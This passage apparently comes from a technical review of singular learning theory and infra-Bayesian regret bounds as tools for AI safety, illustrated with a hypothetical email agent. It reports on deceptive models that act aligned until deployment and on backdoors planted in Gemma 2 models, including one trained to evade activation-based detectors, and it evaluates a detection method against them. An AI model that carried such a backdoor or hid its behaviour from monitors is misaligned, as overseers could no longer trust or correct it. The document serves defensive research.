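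The count of steep directions, which is closer to the LLC, was more specific to each component. But among the circuit's 26 components, its correlation with changes in importance was only 0.09. Ji and colleagues explain that a component already in the circuit becomes more important by acting more strongly along directions that are already steep, which doesn't add to the count.

Singular learning theory differs from an ordinary curvature calculation partly in how it treats directions where the loss rises as slowly as w⁴. In their measurements of the region where Pythia-1B's predictions stayed the same, the first correction to the curvature calculation typically changed the result by about 0.03% at s = 10,000. This fits Vaintrob's doubts about the role of singularities. The measurements cover one model and one main task, so other networks could differ.

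### Removing a bias from a reward model

Wang, Donoway and Murfet applied susceptibilities to a practical problem in a larger model. A *reward model* scores responses, and developers use the scores to train another model. Reward models often give higher scores to long or heavily formatted responses, whether or not they are correct. The researchers used a nine-billion-parameter reward model based on Google's Gemma 2 and about 74,500 pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

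The benchmark RM-Bench has an easy part, where the better response is also longer or more heavily formatted, and a hard part, where it is plainer. The researchers estimated how giving each training pair more weight would affect the loss on each part. They calculated weights that should raise the loss on the easy part and lower it on the hard part, then retrained the model with them.

Accuracy on the hard part rose from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs, and accuracy on the easy part fell from 87.6% to 73.6%. The overall score hardly changed. Reducing the weight of pairs based on length alone worked much less well, so the method was doing more than applying a simple rule about length.

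A serious side effect was a drop in accuracy, from 96.3% to 52.2%, on the easy part of a set of safety-related questions that a model should answer. The researchers suspected that the cause was the low new weights on 2,112 training pairs in which a long answer had beaten a short refusal. When they restored these weights to normal and retrained, accuracy fell by 13.3 percentage points instead of 44.1. This is good evidence for their explanation, because changing the supposed cause removed most of the effect.

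The weights also transferred to other models without being recalculated. Accuracy on the hard part rose by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter one. It rose by only 2.8 points in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which belongs to a different family.

The theory doesn't guarantee any of these results. It predicts the effect of very small changes in the data, but these changes were large enough to give 5.3% of the pairs a negative weight. The researchers implemented negative weights by swapping the preferred and rejected responses, and they describe the success of such large changes as an empirical finding. They used RM-Bench to design the weights and to measure the improvement, and consulted their second benchmark when choosing the settings, so neither was a clean test on unseen cases. Computing the susceptibilities took about 2,000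 hours on Nvidia B200 processors.

### The case for using the theory in alignment

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues start by observing that developers align models mostly by choosing data, such as examples of good behaviour or people's preferences between responses. Developers control these data but understand little about the structures the data produce inside the network.

They worry that a network may learn something simpler than its developers intended, even if the data contain enough information to rule it out. In the earlier example with regions U and V, the Bayesian learner preferred U's simple but slightly inaccurate solutions until it had about 7,100 examples. If U is "obey anyone who sounds like a manager" and V is "check that the sender is authorised", the email agent could learn the first rule even though the second fits the archive better. This argument depends on SGD preferring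 the same solutions as the Bayesian posterior, which Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues present as a hypothesis.

In *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland discusses models that behave the same way in training but differently in use. His main example is a deceptive model that imitates an aligned one until after deployment. He wants interpretability research to tell the two apart by tracing each kind of behaviour to the structure that produces it. He also argues that data matter more than architecture, because networks with the same architecture become completely different models when trained on different data, while different architectures trained on the same data often develop similar internal representations.

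The bracket experiment supports the general concern. Models with perfect training scores learned different rules, and a change in the data that left those scores perfect altered which rule they learned. The experiment doesn't show that singular learning theory is the best way to study the problem. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues consider two objections, that alignment may not require such a deep understanding of structure and that such an understanding may be too hard to reach. They reply that a shallow, empirical understanding was not enough to make earlier dangerous technologies safe, and that difficulty doesn't make the work unnecessary.

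Hoogland's comparison with steam engines also points to a weakness in LLC estimates. Thermodynamics was useful to engineers partly because different people could measure temperature and pressure and get the same answer. LLC estimates depend heavily on the sampler's settings, so they aren't yet reproducible in the same way.

Some claims in the talk go further than the theory supports. Hoogland likens the learning coefficient to the length of a program, but Skalse's polynomial learner, once repaired, has a lower coefficient for a complicated function than for a simple one. A low LLC is therefore weak evidence that a network has learned a simple rule, and no evidence that the rule is harmless. The talk's summary also says the theory explains why neural networks generalise, but Murfet made more limited claims to Skalse, and Hoogland accepts that treating SGD as Bayesian learning leaves a gap.

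One way to narrow that gap would be to develop a theory of some practical sampling algorithm, including how long it takes to approach the Bayesian posterior. Researchers could then compare SGD's behavior with that algorithm instead of with a calculation that no computer can perform.

The emphasis on transitions may also be too narrow. *Developmental interpretability*, the research programme that uses these methods to follow networks through training, looks mainly for abrupt changes. But Pythia-1B learned to match brackets gradually, and an email agent could learn to trust strangers gradually too. A theory of how networks generalise would be valuable for alignment whether or not they learn in sudden steps.

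### Detecting planted backdoors

The experiments so far support singular learning theory as a description, and they include some successful predictions and interventions. They don't test the LLC as a diagnostic. The closest work is *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026), which uses the sampling method behind LLC estimates to detect a *backdoor*, a hidden response that an attacker trains into a model and can set off with a particular trigger.

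The method needs a set of trusted examples on which the model works normally. It samples parameter settings near the trained network and records the loss on each trusted example and on the new input, taking the model's own answer as the correct one. If the new input depends on the same internal processes as the trusted examples, its loss should rise and fall with theirs. A low correlation may mean the model is doing something unusual. The covariance between these losses is called a *Bayesian influence function* and is closely related to susceptibilities.

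Lyons Keenan and colleagues argue that a backdoor must leave ordinary behaviour intact, so it should depend mainly on directions in which the loss on trusted examples is flat. They checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters. It took 208 directions to account for 90% of the gradient's energy (its squared length) on normal images, and 1,605 on images with the trigger. Their mathematical argument assumes that the model is not singular, and they offer it as intuition for real networks.

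They first tested the method on image classifiers, with seven kinds of attack and four data sets. They report a defence effectiveness rating, which is

½ × (1 + fall in the attack's success rate − fall in accuracy on normal inputs).

A perfect detector scores 1 if the attack originally always worked, and a detector that never rejects anything scores 0.5. When 5% of the training data contained the trigger, the best version that judged inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. When 0.1% of the training data contained it, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59. Attacks may also succeed less often at that level, which would lower the maximum possible score.

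The rating combines the two error rates, which an engineer needs separately. If the attack always works and the classifier is otherwise perfect, a detector that misses 4% of triggers and rejects 10% of normal inputs and one that misses 13% and rejects 1% both score 0.93. If one input in 10,000 has the trigger, the first detector gives about 1,000 false alarms for each trigger it catches, and the second about 115. Lyons Keenan and colleagues also chose the threshold that gave the highest rating. This allowed a fair comparison with other detectors, but the rating is probably higher than a threshold fixed in advance would give.

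The results for language models look even stronger. In one test, the researchers trained a two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to give a hostile reply whenever a user's biography suggested they were a software engineer. The method's AUROC was 0.982, while the best of four detectors that read the model's internal activity reached 0.761. In another test, they trained the model to hide the backdoor from such detectors. The method's AUROC was 1.000, and the best of the others reached 0.910. For a simple trigger in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, the method's AUROC was between 0.987 and 0.992.

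Someone must still choose a threshold before the method can be used as an alarm. The researchers suggest one that flags, for example, 5% of trusted examples, which would mean about 50,000 false alarms a year for the email agent. The company would need a stricter threshold and would have to measure how many faults it still caught. Lyons Keenan and colleagues propose first using a detector that needs less computation, because theirs requires repeated calculations with altered copies of the model.

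Planted backdoors also may not resemble faults that arise by themselves. An attacker adds a backdoor to a model that otherwise works normally, so the backdoor may well use separate internal processes. An email agent that is too willing to help a confident stranger might handle the stranger's message with the same processes it uses for ordinary requests. Its loss on that message could then closely track its loss on the trusted examples, and the method would miss the fault. The detector is a promising candidate diagnostic for planted backdoors, but the case for using it on other faults is much weaker.

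An alarm based on the local learning coefficient (LLC) would have to be tested on models rather than single inputs, because the LLC describes a whole network or one of its parts. Researchers would have to measure the alarm's error rates on many models with a particular fault and many without it, using the same sampler settings throughout. They should also check whether the LLC detects faults that the training loss or a simple curvature measurement would miss. To show with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 1%, they would need to test about 300 models without the fault and get no alarms. Developers train far fewer large models than that, so researchers would have to use small ones and then show that the error rates also hold for large ones.

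## What infra-Bayesian regret bounds prove

Infra-Bayesian theorems bound the losses that result from an agent's actions, so they are closer in form to a guarantee than a formula for prediction error is. How useful the bound is depends on the benchmark, because regret compares the agent's loss with the loss of a policy that had better information.

### Ordinary regret and learnability

Suppose the email agent can check a payment request by either replying to the sender or asking the finance office. Each method has a fixed but unknown probability of letting a fraud through, and each fraud that gets through costs one unit. Always using the better method would give the lowest expected loss. The agent's regret in this environment is its expected loss minus that minimum. The agent has to try both methods to find out which is better, so some regret is unavoidable.

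A class of environments is *learnable* if some family of policies, one for each horizon, has average regret per round that tends to zero in every environment of the class as the horizon grows. David Matolcsi's *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* states the definition with a discount rate that approaches one, which has the same effect as lengthening the horizon. Some classes are not learnable, for instance those where the first action may do permanent damage and nothing shows in advance which action is harmful.

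The choice between two methods is a bandit problem, like the one in the harm-bound simulation, and every class of bandits with finitely many actions is learnable. A standard algorithm, UCB (upper confidence bound), takes each action's average reward, adds a margin that is larger for actions it has seldom tried, and picks the action with the highest total. Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, quotes known bounds on regret for K actions, N rounds and losses between 0 and 1. UCB's regret is at most 4√(KN ln N) + 1.5K. For two actions, this is about 1,700 over 10,000 rounds (0.17 per round) and about 21,000 over a million rounds (0.021 per round). For every algorithm, there is some bandit in which its regret is at least √(KN)/20, so no algorithm can improve on this rate of growth, apart from the logarithm.

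### Why the true environment is missing from the class

An ordinary regret bound covers only the environments in its hypothesis class, and a policy with low regret in all of them can still do badly elsewhere. The true environment is normally outside the class, because a program can't store a complete model of a world larger than itself. Matolcsi adds a logical obstacle, which is that such a model would have to correctly predict the agent's own next action, and the agent could follow the policy of doing the opposite.

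A related difficulty, the grain of truth problem, arises when learning agents face each other. Kosoy and Pathak describe two players, Alice and Bob, who each assume that the other's strategy belongs to some class H. But a strategy that achieves low regret against everything in H may lie outside H. If Alice uses a strategy outside H, Bob's assumption is false. Researchers have made some progress, but nobody has found a general and natural class that contains strategies with low regret against all its members.

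There are other ways to relax realizability. *Agnostic* learning makes no assumption about the environment and competes only with the best policy on a fixed list. This works for bandits if the list is short, but the regret grows with the square root of the list's length, and provably no such bound is possible for infinite lists. Adversarial bandit methods let the losses change from round to round, but with infinitely many actions they need the loss to depend on the action in some regular way, such as linearly.

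Another option is to let the regret bound grow with the distance between the environment and the nearest model. Appel and Kosoy (2025) object in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that such a bound typically requires a model that is nearly right everywhere, whereas realistic approximations often fail outside particular regions.

### Laws and worst-case loss

Formally, a law assigns to each situation and action a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The distribution that applies can be any from this set, and it may change over time and depend on everything that has happened so far. In the simplest case, an *infra-bandit*, the set depends only on the current action.

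The set has to be convex, so if it contains two distributions it also contains every mixture of them. This requirement doesn't change the worst-case expected loss, because a mixture never has a higher expected loss than the worst of the distributions being mixed.

Kosoy motivates such sets with the Ellsberg paradox. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People usually value a $100 bet on red from the second urn the same as a $100 bet on black, but they value both less than the same bets on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because the values of the two bets on the second urn would have to add up to $100. If the probability of drawing red from the second urn can be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, each bet on that urn has a worst-case value of $40.

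The *worst-case loss* of a policy under a law is its highest expected loss in any environment that obeys the law. *Infra-Bayesian regret* replaces both terms of ordinary regret with worst cases:

regret of a policy under a law = its worst-case loss − the lowest worst-case loss of any policy under the same law.

Matolcsi calls the imaginary opponent who picks the distributions Murphy. Murphy knows the agent's policy and may plan ahead, for example by causing little loss at first so that the agent learns the wrong lesson. Kosoy treats the adversary mainly as a metaphor for features of the world too hard to model, though it can also stand for a real opponent such as the fraudster.

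Suppose a law says that action A has a probability of loss between 0.2 and 0.4, and action B a probability between 0 and 0.7. The worst-case rule picks A, because 0.4 is lower than 0.7. Over 1,000 rounds the benchmark is therefore a loss of 400, whatever the environment actually does:

| Actual probabilities of loss | Expected loss, always A | Expected loss, always B |
|---|---|---|
| A 0.4, B 0.7 | 400 | 700 |
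| A 0.2, B 0.7 | 200 | 700 |
| A 0.4, B 0 | 400 | 0 |

Always choosing A has an infra-Bayesian regret of zero, and always choosing B has one of 300. In the third row, always choosing A has an ordinary regret of 400, but its infra-Bayesian regret is still zero because, under this law, B's probability of loss could have risen to 0.7 at any time.

An agent that averaged over the possibilities might choose differently. If B's upper limit were 0.5, the midpoints of the ranges would be 0.3 for A and 0.25 for B. An agent that used the midpoints would then choose B, while the worst-case rule would still choose A.

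So far the agent has known the law, but in a learning problem it has a class of laws and doesn't know which hold. Suppose a second law in the class limits B's probability of loss to 0.1. The environment in the third row obeys both laws. Low regret under the second law requires an average loss of about 0.1 or less, so the agent can't just keep choosing A. Appel and Kosoy point out that, in general, an agent with low regret under every law in the class does at least about as well as the best benchmark among the laws that hold.

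### Learning infra-bandits

Every class of infra-bandits is learnable if the number of actions is finite. Matolcsi proves this with a simple strategy. The agent usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far. It occasionally tries the others, less and less often, but never stops trying them.

Let a be the best action under the true law, and let v be its worst-case probability of loss. Whatever Murphy does, each trial of a has an expected loss of at most v, so by the law of large numbers the average loss on a will almost certainly end up at most slightly above v. The agent plays another action regularly only while that action's average loss is no higher than a's. Its overall loss therefore averages at most about v per round, and the occasional trials add a negligible amount to this average as the horizon grows.

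In the two-action example, Murphy could make B harmless for its first 1,000 plays and then raise its probability of loss to 0.7. If A's average loss is 0.4, the agent stays with B for about another 1,333 plays, until B's average also reaches 0.4. By then the agent has lost about 933 units in 2,333 rounds, which equals the benchmark loss. Murphy gains nothing over the whole period, even though the agent keeps choosing a bad action for more than a thousand rounds.

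This strategy does not use the laws. The same policy works for any class of infra-bandits with the same actions. But it has to try every action many times, so it is of little use when there are thousands of actions or a continuous range of them.

Matolcsi also reports a more general theorem of Kosoy's, about environments with hidden states. In an *infra-POMDP*, the agent can't see the state directly but observes something that depends on it. For each state and action, the law gives a convex set of distributions over the next state. A class of these laws is learnable if each law has finitely many states and is *communicating*, which means that the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever Murphy does within the law, so there are no traps.

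### A bound for imprecise bandits

We can know that a problem is learnable without knowing how long learning takes. Kosoy proved explicit rates for a type of problem in which the agent can have infinitely many actions but the laws have a simple structure.

In one example, a controller sets the traffic lights in a small city every day to minimise drivers' waiting time. Residents make a fixed average number of leisure trips, some to the beach and some to the cinema. The split is unpredictable and may depend on the lights. A law describes this situation by fixing only the expected total number of trips. Ordinary bandit methods fail here because the split changes over time, and adversarial ones fail because drivers may suddenly change roads when a red light becomes slightly longer.

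Each law consists of equations F(x, θ, y) = 0, where x is the action, θ stands for the unknown numbers that distinguish one law from another, and y is the expected outcome. The equations must be linear in θ and in y separately. The interval laws in the two-action example are inequalities, so the explicit rates don't apply to them, although the learnability theorem does.

The algorithm, IUCB (imprecise UCB), works as follows:

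1. Keep a set of laws that the outcomes so far have not ruled out.
2. Find the law in the set with the highest guaranteed reward, and play its best action.
3. Repeat that action until the average outcome can narrow the set substantially.
4. Discard the laws that don't fit the average, and return to step 2.

If the chosen law is right about the action, the agent earns at least the reward the law guarantees, which is no lower than the benchmark for the true law. If the chosen law is wrong in a way that reduces reward, the outcomes contradict it and the set of candidate laws shrinks. This bounds the regret because the set can shrink substantially only a limited number of times.

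The regret bound depends on five quantities besides the number of rounds, N:

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| D_Z | number of dimensions needed to describe the laws |
| D_W | number of independent linear equations in each law |
| R | a measure of how unevenly the equations are scaled, similar to a condition number in linear algebra |
| S | the sine of the angle at which the allowed outcomes meet the edge of the possible ones, in the worst case |
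| C | the difference between the highest and lowest rewards |

With suitable settings, the expected regret is

Õ( R · S⁻¹ · D_Z² · D_W^(5/6) · √N + D_Z² · C ),

where Õ hides constant and logarithmic factors. The number of actions doesn't appear, because IUCB only ever plays actions that are best under some law in the class.

The hidden factors can be large. Kosoy gives an example with three outcomes, where the third earns a reward of 1 and the others earn nothing. The probability distributions over these outcomes form a triangle. Each law restricts the distribution to a line through the triangle's centre. The agent's action rotates this line, but the agent doesn't know the line's starting angle. The best action makes the probability of the third outcome exactly 1/3.

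In this example, D_Z is 2, D_W and C are both 1, R is about 1.15 and S is 1/2. With the recommended settings, the explicit regret bound for problems with finitely many outcomes is about 16 million over a million rounds. The bound is vacuous because regret can't exceed a third of a unit per round, or about 333,000 in total. It becomes informative only after about six billion rounds. IUCB may learn far faster than this theorem guarantees.

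Kosoy also proves a better rate for classes with a *gap*. Roughly, this means that whenever an action is best under an over-optimistic law but not under the true law, the average outcomes that the two laws allow for that action differ by at least g. The interval laws illustrate this, although the theorem doesn't cover them. If one law allows B any probability of loss up to 0.7 and another only up to 0.1, the ranges overlap and there is no gap. B could look safe for years and then become dangerous. If the first law instead put B's probability of loss between 0.5 and 0.7, a short trial of B would usually show which law is true.

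With a gap, the bound is

Õ( R² · S⁻² · D_W^(5/3) · D_Z⁴ · (ln N) / g + D_Z² · C ).

As the number of rounds N rises from 10,000 to a million, ln N grows by half and √N grows tenfold. But every other quantity in the main term of the logarithmic bound has a higher power than in the √N bound, so the logarithmic bound may be the larger of the two until N is large.

The lower bounds show that any regret bound must depend on some of these quantities. Ordinary linear bandits are a special case of the framework, so any bound in these terms must grow at least as fast as D_Z√N. The upper bound contains D_Z², which leaves a gap of one factor of D_Z.

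Kosoy shows that S matters by constructing laws whose allowed outcomes barely overlap with the set of possible ones. When S shrinks in proportion to 1/N, the regret grows at least as fast as N^((D−3)/(D−1)), where D is the dimension of the actions. For D = 21 this is N^0.9, which is nearly linear. In the limit the equations become inequalities, which is why the theorem can't simply be extended to inequalities. A separate construction shows that the bound has to grow with R. Nobody knew whether the bound also had to depend on D_W.

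### A general theory of robust decisions

Appel and Kosoy removed the restriction to linear equations. In their framework, a law can be any map from actions to convex sets of distributions over observations. The framework also covers tasks with several steps, if one treats each episode as a single round and the policy for that episode as the action.

Their theory extends the *decision-estimation coefficient* (DEC), which Dylan Foster and colleagues introduced for ordinary environments. The agent starts with an estimate of how the environment behaves and chooses a probability distribution over actions. It can't easily rule out models whose predictions for those actions are within a distance ε of the estimate. The DEC is the largest regret under any of these models when the agent chooses the distribution that minimizes that regret. A low DEC means that the agent can always find actions that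 either have little regret or produce useful information.

Laws require a different definition of distance. An estimate that puts B's probability of loss at exactly 0.05 is compatible with a law that allows anything from 0 to 0.7, although the two look very different. Appel and Kosoy therefore count a law as close to an estimate if every distribution the estimate allows is near some distribution the law allows, even if the reverse is not true. They also replace the sharp cut-off at ε with a gradual one, so that a law slightly more than ε from the estimate still counts in part. They call the result the fuzzy DEC.

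Their algorithm, Estimations to Decisions (E2D), updates its estimate every round and draws an action from the distribution that minimises the fuzzy DEC. Over T rounds, with rewards between 0 and 1, the main theorem gives

regret ≤ 2T · DEC(ε) + α + 2Tδ, with ε = √(β/T).

β limits the estimator's total inaccuracy, and α limits how much it overestimates the reward in total. Each limit may fail with probability δ. The two errors need separate limits. Suppose that under a law an action earns at least 0.7 on average, the environment gives a reward of 0.8, and the estimator keeps predicting 0.9. The prediction is consistent with the law, so it counts as perfectly accurate, but it is always too high.

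For a finite class of laws, Appel and Kosoy construct an estimator that works like a prediction market. Each law has a bettor with some initial wealth, and the estimate serves as the market's odds. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. If the odds kept straying from a true law, that law's bettor would profit steadily and eventually own more than this fixed total, which is impossible, so the inaccuracy must stay limited. Another, pessimistic bettor profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward.

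With |H| laws, the estimator achieves

β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ) and α ≤ √T · (2√(ln 2) + √(2 ln(1/δ))).

With 1,000 laws, a million rounds and δ = 0.001, β is about 14.5, ε is about 0.0038 and α is about 5,400. If the DEC were equal to ε, the regret bound would be about 15,000, or 0.015 per round. This bound is far more informative than the one in the triangle example, but the DEC's value is only assumed here, and for a real problem someone has to prove it.

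The upper and lower bounds don't match. The table leaves out logarithms and the difficulty of estimation:

| How the DEC shrinks | Upper bound on regret | Lower bound on regret |
|---|---|---|
| ε | T^(1/2) | none from this theorem |
| ε^(1/2) | T^(3/4) | T^(1/2) |
| ε^(1/3) | T^(5/6) | T^(3/4) |

The bounds are still good enough to classify problems by whether regret can grow as T raised to a power below 1. E2D achieves this if the DEC shrinks at least as fast as some power of ε and the estimation errors grow more slowly than T. No algorithm achieves it if the DEC shrinks more slowly than every power of ε.

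For the linear problems Kosoy had studied, the new bound is Õ(D_Z · (S⁻¹ + 1) · R · √(D_W · T)). It contains D_Z instead of D_Z², so the main term is about 100 times smaller for a class with 100 dimensions.

Appel and Kosoy also apply the theory to episodes of H steps with S states and A actions per state. Their regret bound over T episodes is Õ(H√(S³AT)), whereas the best earlier bound grew as T^(2/3). Ignoring logarithms and constants, and allowing for different assumptions about the size of the rewards, the new bound is lower only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 50 million episodes for ten states and five actions.

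E2D is not computationally efficient, and Appel and Kosoy left open whether a fast algorithm can match its √T rate for these episodic problems.

### Later results

Kosoy and Pathak made progress on computing time for a narrower problem. The possible actions form a ball, as do the possible outcomes, the reward is linear, and each law is a set of linear equations on the expected outcome. The solution set of these equations also can't be too close to tangent to the ball of outcomes, for the same reason that S mattered before. Their learner has Õ(√T) regret, and both its running time and the factors in the bound grow only polynomially with the size of the problem. No algorithm can improve the dependence on T by more than logarithmic factors.

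A simpler learner illustrates the idea. It repeats one action for a block of rounds and averages the outcomes. It keeps an ellipsoid of the combinations of action and outcome found to be possible so far, and enlarges the ellipsoid when a new average falls outside it. It then picks the action whose worst outcome within the ellipsoid is best. The ellipsoid may never cover everything that the law allows, but it doesn't need to include outcomes that never occur. This learner's regret over T rounds is about T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithms. Over a million rounds, that is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for √T.

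Kosoy and Pathak also show that several small generalisations of the problem are NP-hard, so almost certainly no fast algorithm exists for them. Fast learning with laws may therefore remain limited to special cases.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian agent, for problems with a finite number of outcomes and no states. When observations rule out some possible futures, the agent keeps a record of the value they would have had, whereas a Bayesian would discard them. This record keeps its later choices consistent with its original plan. In an experiment with uncertainty that the agent couldn't express as probabilities, its worst-case regret was lower than that of the classical agents they compared it with, but this result is not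 a new regret bound.

### The scope of a proved bound

Each bound applies to a particular algorithm. The bounds for IUCB and E2D don't cover an agent that plans for the worst case, such as the one built by Aryal and colleagues, because that agent chooses its actions differently.

The environment must also obey at least one law in the class for the whole period. This assumption is weaker than ordinary realizability because a law can leave most of the environment's behavior unspecified. A designer could always satisfy it by adding a law that allows everything, but the worst case under that law may be a loss in every round, and then every policy has zero regret. The bound is useful only if some law in the class is both true and restrictive enough to make a good result achievable.

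The theorem limits only losses that the agent can calculate from its own actions and observations, so it doesn't cover a leak that nobody reports to the email agent.

Finally, the bound applies to the expected total loss over a horizon. Suppose that each leak counts as one unit of loss, that under the true law some policy guarantees at most 1,000 expected leaks in a million messages, and that the regret bound is the 15,000 from the example with 1,000 laws. The theorem then limits the expected number of leaks to 16,000. If the bound continues to grow as √T, the bound on average regret won't fall to one leak per million messages until the agent has handled more than 200 trillion messages.

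## What a regret bound says about an agent's actions in use

An advocate of infra-Bayesianism could object that its theorems need no separate check against deployment. A network trained by SGD learns from a fixed dataset before it is deployed, so someone has to show that results about that dataset carry over to deployment. An agent that learns by acting has no separate training phase, and its regret already counts what it does in every round, from its first message to its millionth.

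Some theorems from learning theory concern an agent's actions after deployment. The finite-class bound stops applying when a fraudster sends a rare message repeatedly, because the source of the messages has changed. An infra-Bayesian regret bound still applies if the true law leaves the fraudster free to do this. It also covers an environment that reacts to the agent, such as a fraudster who studies its replies before writing again. If the company runs the analysed algorithm in an environment that obeys one of the laws, the bound limits deployed behaviour and counts as a guarantee.

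The objection assumes that the agent keeps learning. If the company freezes the agent's policy after a year, the regret sum does not include its later actions. Even while the agent is learning, it can do serious harm and keep its regret within the bound.

### Totals and single actions

Suppose the email agent chooses among 10 actions, the loss in each round is between 0 and 1, and the agent's expected regret over 1,000,000 rounds is at most √(10 × 1,000,000), or about 3,200. (This leaves out constants and logarithms. With them, the UCB bound quoted earlier is about 47,000.) With a bound of 3,200, the expected excess loss per round averages at most about 0.3% of the worst possible loss, which would be good for sorting mail.

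But an agent that chooses perfectly in 996,800 rounds and as badly as possible in the other 3,200 also satisfies the bound. The bad rounds can come at any time, including all in a row. At a million messages a year, they could all fall within little more than a day.

Some bounds hold at every horizon at once, so they restrict early mistakes more than a bound that holds at only one. If regret is at most √(10n) after n rounds, the agent can make at most 100 of the worst mistakes in its first 1,000 rounds. But a long record without mistakes doesn't tighten the limit on later ones. An agent that has made none by round 996,800 could still make one in nearly all of the next 3,200 rounds.

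The bound also limits expected regret, which is an average over chance. An agent with a 99.7% chance of no regret and a 0.3% chance of the worst loss in every round has an expected regret of about 3,000. A company that runs only one such agent would want a bound that holds with high probability instead.

A regret bound also requires losses to lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. If deleting the customer database is 100,000 times as bad as a clumsy reply, the deletion has a loss of 1 and the clumsy reply 0.00001. A regret of 3,200 then allows thousands of deletions, while a million clumsy replies add up to a loss of only 10, so the bound doesn't restrict clumsy replies.

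A better algorithm can't remove the problem entirely. The lower bound for bandits shows that every algorithm has an expected regret of at least 158 in some bandit with 10 actions and a million rounds, because it has to try actions to find out how good they are. Limiting the risk of each action requires a different kind of theorem, such as the harm bound of Bengio and colleagues, which assumes that the true theory is among the candidates considered.

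### Traps

Learning by trial and error works only if the agent can recover from its errors. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* illustrates this with two environments. In one, taking action A in the first round leads to Heaven, where every later round has the lowest possible loss, and taking action B leads to Hell, where every later round has the highest. In the other, A leads to Hell and B leads to Heaven.

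Let the lowest loss be 0 and the highest 1, and suppose a policy chooses A first with probability p. Over a long horizon, its average regret per round is 1 − p in the first environment and p in the second. These add up to 1, so the average regret is at least 1/2 in at least one environment. A longer horizon doesn't help, because the agent learns which environment it is in only when it can no longer change the outcome. The class is therefore not learnable. Infra-Bayesianism has the same problem, since every ordinary environment is also a law.

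The learnability theorems exclude such classes, for example by requiring that the agent can get from any state to any other. Matolcsi points out that the real world is full of traps, most obviously death, and that infra-Bayesianism isn't meant to solve this problem. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers the problem especially acute when other agents are involved, because they remember what the agent did. If the email agent insults a supplier, it can apologise, but it can't return to the state before the insult.

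An irreversible event is a trap in the mathematical sense only if it permanently reduces how well the agent can do. Nobody can recall a leaked payroll file, but if the agent can still do as well in later rounds, the leak adds one unit to its total loss and the theorem still applies. If the leak drives away the company's clients and makes every later round worse, it is a trap. The theorem may therefore cover an event that the company regards as a disaster, but it counts the event as an ordinary loss.

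Regret bounds are also weaker when the agent can undo some actions only slowly. In environments with states, the bounds usually grow with the *diameter*, the longest expected time the agent needs to get from one state to another. Kosoy explains that this growth is necessary because a trap can develop as the diameter goes to infinity. If winning back a client's trust takes 100,000 rounds, one mistake can spoil a tenth of the rounds in a million-round horizon.

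Kosoy also gives an example in which learning is slow even though no action has lasting consequences. An agent at a terminal enters zeros and ones and gets a reward only after entering the right password. If the password is wrong, the agent starts again. Finding a 20-digit password takes about 520,000 attempts on average, or more than ten million rounds, although the environment has a short description and the agent can reach any state quickly. So even without traps, no regret bound can guarantee fast learning in every environment that is simple to describe.

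Kosoy has proposed several ways to deal with traps, including the *expanding safety envelope*. The agent starts with some actions that its designers know are safe, and uses what it learns from them to identify other safe actions. A theorem would compare the agent with the best policy that uses only the safe actions the agent can discover this way. The email agent might start by writing drafts for an employee to send, and learn from the employee's corrections which replies it could send on its own. Kosoy notes that for an agent with a rich set of hypotheses, the discovery of new safe actions can only be approximate.

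In earlier work, Kosoy studied agents that can hand a decision to a person. The theorem assumes that the person never enters a trap and sometimes takes the best action. That assumption may hold in an office with careful staff, but it fails if the employees could themselves fall for a forged invoice.

A more ambitious proposal is a *metacognitive* agent, which can run programs internally and learn from their outputs. Running a program rarely does permanent harm, so the agent can learn about computation by trial and error even if the outside world contains traps. It would then use that knowledge to plan. Planning well with traps is hard even for an agent that knows all the possibilities, because approximating the best policy for a given prior is already NP-hard with a few simple hypotheses. But better planning can't make up for missing information. If Heaven and Hell are equally likely behind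 each action, an agent with unlimited computing power still has a one in two chance of choosing Hell.

### Failures outside the hypothesis class

Kosoy said on Filan's podcast AXRP (2021) that virtually all theoretical research on reinforcement learning had assumed that the truth is among the agent's hypotheses. Matolcsi shows that low regret in a broad class of environments doesn't guarantee that an agent will behave sensibly outside it.

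The agent in his example has a good action, with a loss of 0, and a bad action, with a loss of 1. After each action it sees a 0 or a 1, which doesn't affect its loss. Its hypothesis class contains only bandits, so in every hypothesis the probability of seeing a 1 depends only on the current action. The agent takes the bad action as long as the observations run 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. After the first departure from this pattern, it takes the good action forever.

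In a bandit, the pattern soon breaks by chance. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the agent takes the bad action in the first round, again in the second with probability 1/2, again in the third with probability 1/4, and so on. The expected number of bad rounds is 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. It is at most about 2.2 in any bandit. Over a million rounds, that gives an average regret of about two millionths, far below what most algorithms achieve.

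If the observations do alternate, the agent takes the bad action in every round. The environment is very simple, but it is not a bandit, so the theorem doesn't cover it. A little noise in the observations wouldn't necessarily stop the agent from taking the bad action. Matolcsi describes a similar policy that tolerates a limited number of breaks in the pattern and still has low regret in every bandit.

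He admits that the policy is contrived and that it isn't clear why training would produce it. But the policy fails on an alternating sequence, which is natural in many environments, rather than on a random string that the agent is unlikely ever to see. The agent is free to mishandle the sequence only because every hypothesis in its class assigns a very low probability to a long run of it.

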